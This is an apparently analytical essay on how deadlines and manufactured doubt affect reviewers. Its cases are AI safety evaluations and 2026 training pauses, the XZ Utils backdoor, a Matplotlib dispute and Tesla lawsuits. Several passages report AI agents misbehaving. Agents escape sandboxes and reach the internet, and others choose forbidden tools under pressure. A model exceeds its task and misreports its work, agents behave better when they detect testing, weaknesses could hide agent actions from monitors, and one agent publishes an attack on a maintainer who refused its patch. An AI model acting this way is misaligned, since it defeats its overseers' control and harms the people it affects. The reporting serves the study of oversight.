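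A fixed launch date is also less efficient than a threshold. A reviewer who must always decide at time 0.76, and picks whichever answer the evidence favours then, would be wrong about 19% of the time. A reviewer who can stop early in clear cases and continue in doubtful ones would take the same time on average but be wrong 12% of the time. A company that wants both speed and safety would do better to let the date depend on the results.

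These numbers only illustrate what happens in a long evaluation. Researchers developed the decision model for choices that take a second or two, such as whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. It assumes that evidence about one question with two possible answers arrives in a single stream at a constant rate. Evaluators of an AI model ask many questions, invent new tests as they learn, and sometimes discover a danger nobody had thought to ask about. They may also reasonably demand more evidence to call a model safe than to call it unsafe.

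More time doesn't help, either, if the tests can't reveal the problem. The drift is then zero, and the reviewer is wrong half the time, however long the decision takes. If a model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, the drift can point toward the wrong answer, and a longer evaluation then makes the reviewer more confident in that answer.

### People and AI agents under time pressure

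In experiments on people who use AI advice, time pressure has a less uniform effect than in the formula. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. The advice improved performance overall, but in 7% of cases the experts dropped a correct estimate after the AI gave them a wrong one. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the experts move further toward the bad advice. With only 28 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on how often the reversals happened.

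In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) asked online participants to predict students' results with the help of an AI prediction, varying the time allowed for each case from 10 to 25 seconds. Participants with more time were better at moving away from a wrong AI prediction. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time when the AI was less confident, and combining this with an explanation helped them correct its mistakes. A safety team could similarly shorten routine tests and use the days it saves to examine ambiguous results. The method fails when the AI is confidently wrong, because those cases get the least time.

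Both experiments involved decisions that take seconds or minutes, and neither measured how many errors a team makes when it has one week instead of eight. But they suggest that a hurried reviewer relies more on whatever answer is already available. For a safety team, that might be the previous model's good results or a colleague's expectation that the new model will pass. According to the Sun Journal, employees expected GPT-4o to pass.

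AI agents can also behave worse under pressure. *PropensityBench* (2025), by a team led by Scale AI researchers, tested models in nearly 6,000 simulated scenarios. In each scenario, the agent had a task and several tools, including a harmful one it was told not to use. The researchers then raised the pressure step by step, for example by shortening a deadline or threatening a financial loss. On average, the models chose the forbidden tool in about 19% of scenarios without pressure and about 47% with it. The rate under pressure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

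These averages combine several kinds of pressure, so they don't isolate the effect of a deadline. The tools were also simulated, and some models may have realised that nothing was at stake. Even so, an evaluator who tests an agent only on tasks without time pressure may overestimate how well it will behave for a customer in a rush.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI began to accept delays after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the company's own policy may already have required it to pause development. OpenAI immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research systems, where they could run code or reach the internet.

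OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

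The same post describes a deadline that protects review. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The GPT-4o launch would go ahead when testing time ran out unless the testers had found something alarming, whereas under the August rule the work pauses when time runs out. Reviewers no longer have to prove a danger before the deadline, and anyone who wants to continue has a reason to help them reach an answer quickly.

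An incident a month later suggests that such a rule is hard to follow. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got round its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the response took about five times as long as allowed.

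OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, making the end of the pause depend on a condition rather than a date. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs before training resumed on 1 October.

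The pause therefore gave OpenAI time to find real problems, but it didn't show that OpenAI had found them all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

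### The release that slipped

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI said that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual conference for software developers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026).

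The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks but also more inclined to exceed its authority. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests it went beyond its assigned task without checking back and did not accurately disclose what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which Jain did not identify.

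This is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities than a promise of more time, because the company gave up a release date after seeing an unfavourable result. It also weakens the argument that competition leaves a developer no choice. OpenAI let its October date pass while competing closely with Anthropic, and was still raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

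But the circumstances made the decision easier than usual. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so customers still had a product to use. The company was under heavy scrutiny after the summer's security incidents, and another one involving a new model could have harmed it more than a delay. Altman had also publicly backed a slower pace of development. A start-up with no earlier model to sell, or a company under little scrutiny, might well decide differently.

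The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after it held back GPT-6.1. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how far a model acts as people intend). But it was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The omissions resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1.

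That doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standard. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, and OpenAI may have thought the fault tolerable alongside stronger safeguards. To tell whether the standard dropped, an outsider would need the results of the same tests on all three models and a pass mark that OpenAI had fixed beforehand. Without a fixed pass mark, a company under pressure can meet its deadline by changing what counts as good enough.

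Later statements suggest that OpenAI expects more delays. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the company told Axios its safety requirements might hold up releases. Unnamed OpenAI employees also said that some unreleased models might never reach the public, though the company had not announced a general halt.

Anthropic also pushed back its dates. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he called the setbacks "costly delays" but said that no particular safety problem had prompted the training delay. Each company loses less by waiting when a close rival also slows down, although neither can be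 sure how long the other will wait.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models. Unlike a launch date, which limits the time for review, this rule sets a minimum. Reviewers have at least two weeks even if a manager is in a hurry, unless the company waives the rule.

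## Pressure on a lone maintainer at XZ Utils

Unlike OpenAI's testers, who had a launch date and knew who had set it, Lasse Collin had no deadline when strangers began telling him in 2022 that he was too slow. Collin maintained XZ Utils, an open-source file-compression program included in many versions of Linux. He reviewed the changes other people proposed, called patches, and accepted or refused them. The strangers soon began urging him to give someone else the power to accept patches too. He took on a co-maintainer, who later released versions that contained malicious code.

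### The messages of 2022

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, apparently harmless patches to the project's public mailing list. The complaints started the following April, from accounts in the names of Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) gives the sequence:

| Date in 2022 | Sender | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April | Kumar | Complains that patches wait on the list for years |
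| 19 May | Ens | Asks whether anyone still maintains the Java version of XZ |
| 19 May | Collin | Apologises, says his resources are too limited, and adds that Tan may get a bigger role |
| 27 May | Kumar | Complains that a patch has waited more than a month |
| 7 June | Kumar | Writes that nothing will progress without a new maintainer and that Collin has lost interest |
| 8 June | Collin | Denies it, mentions long-term mental health problems, and points out that XZ is an unpaid hobby |
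| 14 June | Kumar | Accuses Collin of choking the project and asks why he is putting off a change of maintainer |
| 21 June | Ens | Sympathises, then suggests that Collin hand over one of the two versions |
| 22 June | Kumar | Asks why Tan can't accept the patch directly |
| 29 June | Collin | Replies that Tan is "practically a co-maintainer already" |

The complaints had some basis, since Collin admitted he was behind. But he had already accepted four of Tan's patches when Kumar first complained about the wait for one of them, and nobody writing these messages named any harm that a longer wait would cause users. The urgency looks manufactured, even though nobody set a deadline.

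Collin handed over control gradually. By the end of December 2022 Tan could add changes to the project directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. The first malicious version came out on 24 February 2024 and a second on 9 March. On 25 March an account in the name of Hans Jansen asked Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt the newest release, and other unfamiliar accounts supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later.

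Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the malicious code by chance while investigating a technical problem. He warned Debian privately on 28 March, and Debian went back to an older version the same day. According to The Intercept (2024), the code could have let an attacker take control of vulnerable machines. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, reported that the code had reached only a small number of leading-edge distributions.

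### What is known and what is inferred

The messages and their dates are public, as is the fact that Tan's account released the malicious versions. The claim that Kumar and Ens were invented is an inference. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports a widespread belief that they were sock puppets, accounts that someone creates to pose as other people. The timeline calls this likely, and the course slides *XZ Utils Timeline* state it as fact.

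The main evidence is security journalist Brian Krebs's observation, repeated in the timeline, that many of the email addresses had never appeared elsewhere on the internet, even in data breaches. The claim that they never appeared on the list again needs correcting, because someone writing as Dennis Ens contacted Collin again in March 2024 to ask about the speed of the Java version. A real user might do that, but so might someone maintaining a false identity.

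Nobody has publicly proved who was behind any of these names, including Tan's. The clues are weak. Alejandro Colomar, a programmer, analysed timestamps in the project's records for signs of who Tan was and might work for, but then found a mistake in his analysis with the help of another programmer's script, according to an email from Bachmeyer (2024), *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*.

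How much the pressure achieved is also uncertain. The timeline concludes that it worked, but Collin mentioned a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, before either account had called for a new maintainer, so the later messages may only have hastened a decision he was already considering. Tan was also helping him outside the mailing list, where outsiders can't see what Tan said or asked for.

### Why Collin was easy to press

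Collin had no employer to set his priorities and no established colleague to share the decision. Many other maintainers are in the same position. In a survey by Tidelift, a company that sells services for open-source software, 44% of maintainers said they worked alone, and 58% had quit or considered quitting.

The complaints to Collin also seemed to come from many people. Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes an Ars Technica account in which several other people with no history on the list joined Kumar and Ens. Complaints from separate people are good evidence that a project has a problem. Suppose a user is three times as likely to complain if a maintainer is neglecting the project. Three unconnected complaints then multiply the odds of neglect by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If one person wrote all three, they count as a single complaint and multiply the odds by only 3. If that person would have complained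 whatever the state of the project, the odds don't change at all. Collin couldn't easily tell which of these cases he faced.

Tan, meanwhile, offered to help. *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) describes a maintainer who burns out while only the attacker offers to help, so the attacker inherits the trust the maintainer has built up. Taking on a willing contributor is also what people advise overloaded maintainers to do. Russ Allbery, quoted in *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (Lucas, 2024), called it a "sad irony" that Collin had followed this advice exactly.

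XZ Utils had no published rule for how long choosing a co-maintainer should take or what a candidate had to show. If Collin postponed the decision, people could raise it again in the next email, and he had to answer for the delay as if it were a personal failing. With a rule, he could have replied, for example, that the project chose new maintainers once a year and that more emails would not bring the date forward.

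### The Matplotlib dispute

In February 2026 an AI agent's account, named MJ Rathbun, tried to pressure a different maintainer after he had made his decision. The agent had proposed a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, refused it. The account then published a long attack on him by name. Shambaugh explains in a follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that Matplotlib requires human involvement in new code contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The maintainers later agreed that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding anyway.

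The refusal stood, and the account posted an apology, quoted in Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*. But Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its post attacking him instead of reading his account or the full discussion.

It is unclear how much a human directed the agent. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator admitted telling the agent to blog often and to answer comments without asking first, but denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The agent's personality file included an instruction not to back down when it was right. The agent could edit this file, and the operator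 could not say when that line was added.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. One of his reasons is that the proposal, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. A person is unlikely to have done all that work by hand, but an operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point. Nobody has published logs of the operator's messages, and Shambaugh acknowledges that the whole account could be invented. Even if it is true, a person chose to let the agent publish without review and left it running for six days after the attack.

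Shambaugh had a policy to cite and colleagues to consult, and Collin had neither. That probably made it easier for Shambaugh to resist, but the pressure on him was also cruder. It came from a self-declared AI, over a minor change, with no friendly volunteer waiting to take over. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that an agent the institute was testing had pressed a real maintainer to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer refused.

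### A second approver

A rule that two people must approve every change would have stopped Tan from adding the malicious files alone. If two reviewers each miss one malicious change in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in 25 will get past both.

Reviewers' mistakes are often related. Tan hid the code among test files that reviewers had little reason to read closely, and a second reviewer might have skipped them too. In June 2023 Hans Jansen sent patches that the attack later relied on, though the timeline notes that they could have been innocent. Collin, an honest maintainer, accepted and reworked them without seeing a danger before Tan added the final version.

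The second approver must also be independent of the person who benefits. On 20 March 2024 Collin sent the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, a patch that named him and Tan as maintainers of its XZ code. The patch, *MAINTAINERS*, lists Tan as its only reviewer. The kernel's developers still had to accept it, but Tan's review was not an independent check.

A lone maintainer has to find a second person before they can follow a two-person rule, and at XZ that search gave Tan a way into the project. Messmer argued on the social network Mastodon that maintainers inevitably hand projects on, so how many maintainers a project has is a matter of security. A foundation, or a company that depends on the software, could choose a reviewer it already knows and lend them to a small project. Such help remains scarce. In mid-2026 Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source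 software, listed only one person as having changed the code in one of the XZ project's repositories over the past year.

### Waiting periods and emergencies

A fixed waiting period would have made the emails of 2022 pointless, because complaints could not have shortened it. But it would not have exposed Tan, who contributed for more than two years before releasing anything malicious. Waiting before adopting a new release is more promising. Freund raised the alarm 33 days after the first malicious version appeared, so a 14-day wait would have been too short, but a 60-day wait would have kept out both malicious versions.

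Waiting only postpones the harm unless somebody runs or examines the software in the meantime. Debian already releases software in stages. The first malicious version reached its "unstable" edition in two days and its "testing" edition in ten. This exposed users of those editions but gave them a chance to notice problems before it could reach the stable edition.

Delay can also hurt an attacker more than an honest contributor, whose patch is usually just as useful a month later. In late February 2024, a developer proposed a change elsewhere in Linux that would apparently have defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that this made the attacker hurry.

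Some updates really are urgent, though. Waiting T days is worthwhile on average if:

p × f × H > e × c × T

Here p is the chance that an update is malicious, f is the chance that someone discovers this during the wait, and H is the harm the update would otherwise do. On the other side, e is the chance that the update fixes a real emergency, and c is the harm from each day without the fix. The formula ignores any harm from delaying routine updates.

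Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious, half of those are discovered during a 14-day wait, and each would do 10,000 units of harm. The wait then prevents an average of 5 units of harm per update. If one update in 50 is an emergency fix and each day without it does 10 units of harm, the wait causes an average of 2.8 units of harm per update, so it is worth having. If one in 20 is an emergency fix, the wait causes 7 units and does more harm than good. In September 2026 curl brought a release forward by two weeks to fix a serious flaw, and a compulsory 14-day wait would have cancelled that gain.

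An exemption for emergencies solves this only if claiming urgency is not enough to get one. The waiting period can also apply to approvals but not to reversing them. Debian needed time to judge whether a new version was safe, but it was right to remove the malicious one on the day of Freund's warning. Similarly, a project can take months to give someone control and suspend it within minutes.

### Confirmation and refusal by default

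A reviewer can check a claim of urgency by asking someone the claimant didn't choose, through a channel the claimant doesn't control. Collin could have asked the Linux distributions he supplied whether slow releases were causing them trouble. He could have tested the complaint this way without finding out who Kumar was.

By 2024 such a check would have been harder for outsiders. The project's contact address forwarded mail to both Collin and Tan, and Tan controlled its website. A Debian developer who used that address to ask whether the March update was urgent might have got the answer from Tan. Writing to Collin privately would have avoided this, but he might have vouched for Tan in good faith. Confirming that a request comes from a real maintainer does not show that the maintainer is honest. A more useful check on an emergency fix is whether someone independent can reproduce the flaw.

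If nobody can confirm the claim in time, the reviewer needs a default. Under refusal by default, a request fails if nobody approves it before its deadline. The clerk's €48,000 stays in the account at five o'clock, and a coding agent leaves the command unrun and continues with other work. XZ already worked this way in practice, since nothing changed unless Collin acted, but without a written rule his silence looked like neglect. A rule could state that a request for maintainer rights lapses after 60 days and that nobody may renew it for six months.

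Refusing a change is not always safer, because if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, refusing the fix leaves every user exposed. A reviewer who can't decide in time should then look for an easily reversed step, such as switching off the affected feature or restoring an older version, as Debian did. Users lose some function for a few days, but the reviewer gains time to examine the permanent fix.

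## Disputed records in two Tesla lawsuits

A reviewer with plenty of time may still fail to reach a conclusion if someone casts doubt on the evidence. In court, each side can openly challenge the other's records, and a judge must decide how seriously to take the challenge. Two lawsuits over fatal crashes involved Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. In one, Tesla would not confirm that recordings of its chief executive, Elon Musk, were real. In the other, it said it did not have crash data that the plaintiffs later recovered from the car's computer.

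### Musk's recorded statements

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in California in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier with Autopilot on. His family sued, arguing that Tesla had overstated what the system could do. Their evidence included recordings of Musk. In one from 2016, he apparently said that two Tesla models could already "drive autonomously with greater safety than a person", according to The Star's *Elon, or deepfake* (2023).

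Tesla told the court that it could neither admit nor deny that the recordings were authentic. In its filing, quoted by Boing Boing (2023), Tesla noted that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes. These are recordings fabricated or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they never did. Tesla also opposed the family's request to question Musk, arguing that he could not recall details of the statements.

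In the quoted filing, Tesla raised the possibility of forgery without alleging that any particular recording was forged, so it made no claim that the family could disprove. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) later overstated this by reporting that Tesla's lawyers had claimed a video was a deepfake.

In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's arguments "deeply troubling" because they would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by mentioning deepfakes. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours so that the family's lawyers could ask him which statements he had made. Fortune (2023) called this an elegant solution. It also took little effort, since Musk worked for Tesla and was the person best placed to settle what the company said it didn't know. He might still have answered that he couldn't remember, but he would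 have had to say so under oath.

Tesla settled with the family on undisclosed terms in April 2024, shortly before the trial was due to begin, so no jury had to decide whether the recordings were real.

### The missing crash data

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and looked away from the road. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Kushner (2026) recounts in *Paint It Black* that the couple had pulled over to look at the stars.

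Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla, arguing that the company should have restricted Autopilot to the large roads it was designed for, and that the car had detected the Tahoe but failed to warn the driver. Tesla replied that it instructs owners in its manuals to stay ready to intervene at all times, according to Fortune (2025). To prove their case, the plaintiffs needed to know what the car had detected in the last seconds before the crash. The best evidence was the "collision snapshot", a file of camera and sensor data from around the time of the crash.

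Tesla told the plaintiffs that it had no such file. According to Electrek (2025), a trade site strongly critical of Tesla in this case, the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla's server within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs' expert, Alan Moore, reconstructed this sequence from the car's Autopilot computer. Bolado (2025) reported in *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* that Moore told the jury Tesla had deleted crash data.

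Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Electrek credits Moore, while the Washington Post, quoted by FlowingData (2025), credits a hacker known as greentheonly. Working in a Starbucks near Miami airport, the hacker found the data within minutes in a forensic copy of the computer's contents. Both may be right, since the hacker could have located the files that Moore then explained in court. The files also confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot.

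At the time, Autopilot computers routinely uploaded crash data and then marked the local copy for deletion, according to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, so the deletion in the car does not by itself suggest a cover-up. It is harder to explain what happened to the copy on Tesla's server. *Tesla denied having fatal crash data until a hacker found it* repeats a claim from the Washington Post's report that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Tesla's lawyers said the company had believed it no longer had the data. They denied that it had hidden anything on purpose, and no court is known to have found that it did.

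The recovered data helped the plaintiffs. According to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026), the data showed that the car had detected that it was heading off the edge of the drivable area, yet it neither alerted McGee nor braked.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The plaintiffs had earlier refused a confidential settlement, partly because they wanted the public to know about the fight over the data, according to The Spokesman-Review.

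Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support the appeal and want the court to cancel the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut them to about $129 million. Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argue that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The plaintiffs answered in September 2026 that the jury had enough evidence to conclude that the car was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*) reported Tesla's argument that McGee's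 recklessness caused the crash.

### Three kinds of doubt

Sometimes nobody has the evidence. The Marquette post discusses a more recent crash in which the driver, Michael Butler, left the road at 73 mph. When the post was written, nobody had established what he was doing. An investigator can look for witnesses or phone records, but if nothing turns up, the question stays open and a court decides the case based on which side has the burden of proof.

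In the Huang case, by contrast, the evidence existed, but Tesla suggested it might be false without giving reasons specific to any recording, which is fabricated uncertainty. It is better to first ask what supports the suggestion, and to question anyone who would know, than to look for more evidence, because whoever raised the doubt can raise it again about anything new.

In the Benavides case, a gap in the evidence arose from how Tesla had handled its copy of the record. The plaintiffs had no control over the file, whether Tesla deleted it on purpose or lost track of it. In US federal courts, if a party fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic records for a lawsuit, and nobody can restore or replace them, the court may order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But it may presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if it finds that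 the party intended to deprive the other side of them. A company therefore risks much less by losing records through carelessness than by destroying them deliberately.

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether someone created a gap in the records or nobody could have avoided it. Until the plaintiffs recovered the snapshot, they had only Tesla's word that it did not exist. But they knew what to ask for, unlike the officials whom Cruise briefed about its robotaxi crash. They also had reason to be suspicious, because Tesla had often been quick to produce customers' data that helped rebut claims against the company.

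A second copy of the data is the most direct protection. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher quoted in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), said the car's main computer contains a small memory card with a fuller set of data that is very difficult to extract. He speculated that the plaintiffs' expert had used this card. If the car had also sent the snapshot to someone independent of Tesla, the plaintiffs would not have needed a hacker to get the data.

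### The liar's dividend

The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron described the wider danger behind the Huang argument in 2019. When people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can more plausibly call it fake, without having to make a deepfake or point to one of the recorded event. They called this benefit the liar's dividend.

*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how the tactic might work at the International Criminal Court, where a commander faced with a video of an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. The claim "need not ultimately persuade" the judges to be useful, because the prosecution still has to spend time and money answering it, and a case may have hundreds of recordings.

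Several American defendants have already argued that evidence against them could be a deepfake. Kellner (2025), in *The End of Reality*, lists the prosecution of Guy Reffitt over the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, in which his lawyer made this argument about some of the evidence. Starling Lab (2026), a research centre at Stanford, observes that very few deepfakes have reached the courts, but unsupported claims that evidence is deepfaked have. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* reports that researchers had not yet seen this tactic in proceedings over mass atrocities.

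The same denial could work against records of what an AI system did. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that AI agents increasingly retrieve footage, transcribe calls and compile timelines of incidents. Someone implicated by such a timeline can dismiss the recordings and logs behind it as fabrications.

### Does the denial work?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested the idea with political scandals in five online experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. They then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement calling the story false.

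One version of the statement stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents. The table shows how much support for the politician rose, compared with no response, in the two experiments that used both text and video. The rise is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. Schiff and colleagues cite a convention that treats 0.1 as a small effect and 0.2 as a medium one.

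| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are to blame | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

False denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. In the 2021 experiment, about 44% of those who read the story and saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who also saw a denial. It is less clear whether the denials changed people's beliefs. Three earlier comparisons found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. A later experiment asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words, and denials reduced belief from 44% to about 36%. Some participants may have supported the politician for fighting back, regardless of whether they believed the story.

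When Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial, the difference in support was too small to distinguish from chance. Politicians may have gained about as much from lying before deepfakes. Or fear of deepfakes may now make plain denials more believable too, which the experiment couldn't test.

The video results may also be out of date, because AI video has become far more convincing since 2022. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested video again in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words in a speech. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who read the deepfake claim rated the two politicians'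 leadership ability at 4.4 and 4.1, compared with 3.0 for both after an apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video.

This contradicts the earlier result less directly than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared denying a video with saying nothing, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared denying it with apologising, which confirms that the politician did wrong. The apology may have lowered the ratings more than the denial raised them. Greater suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. A large experiment that used recent video and compared denial, silence and apology would give a clearer answer.

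Neither study involved judges or jurors. Unlike a voter, who can leave the question unresolved, a judge can demand grounds for the claim, call witnesses and order forensic tests. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why a company might make such a claim in public than of how it would fare in court.

### How far a suggestion should move a judge

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives a judge a way to weigh a bare suggestion of forgery. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a chance of one in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999:

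odds of forgery after the challenge = odds before × P(challenge | forged) / P(challenge | genuine)

The two probabilities are the chance that a party would challenge a forged recording and the chance that it would challenge a genuine one.

Suppose that one in 1,000 damaging recordings is a forgery, and that the parties they damage challenge 90% of forgeries and 30% of genuine recordings. Among 100,000 recordings, they would challenge 90 of the 100 forgeries and 29,970 of the 99,900 genuine recordings. Forgeries would then make up only 0.3% of the 30,060 challenged recordings, which is three times their share of all recordings but still tiny.

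Now suppose that a forensic test finds signs of editing in 80% of forgeries and, by mistake, in 2% of genuine recordings. A positive result multiplies the odds by another 40, provided that the test's errors have nothing to do with which recordings people challenge. The result still depends heavily on how common forgeries were to begin with:

| Chance of forgery beforehand | After a bare challenge | After a challenge and a positive test |
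|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 5% | 14% | 86% |
| 20% | 43% | 97% |

The formula also limits how much a liar should gain from the liar's dividend before a careful judge. If parties challenged every damaging recording, real or not, the two probabilities would be equal and a challenge would carry no information. So as more people use the tactic, a judge should give each challenge less weight. But convincing fakes are also becoming more common, which raises the starting probability that a recording is fake and makes it reasonable to check more of them.

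Much of the difficulty lies in choosing that starting probability. Tesla's filing relied on the number of deepfakes of Musk in circulation, which would be relevant to an anonymous clip on social media. But Musk made the 2016 statement in front of a conference audience, before the word "deepfake" existed. A judge should ask how often recordings with a known event, date and publisher are forgeries, and the answer is probably far below one in 1,000.

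Forged evidence does sometimes reach courts. In the California case Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that a witness's face in a video hardly moved and that her mannerisms seemed to repeat. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, had submitted deepfakes as testimony, according to Heaton, Cleary and Navin in *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*. Starling Lab notes that lawyers who present false evidence risk their licences, so forgeries may be rarer when both sides have lawyers. Nobody knows the true rate, because undetected forgeries aren't counted.

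### Proposed rules for US courts

Under the current Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, has prepared but not approved an addition for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party that calls an item a deepfake must first produce enough evidence to support that finding. If it does, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely authentic than not.

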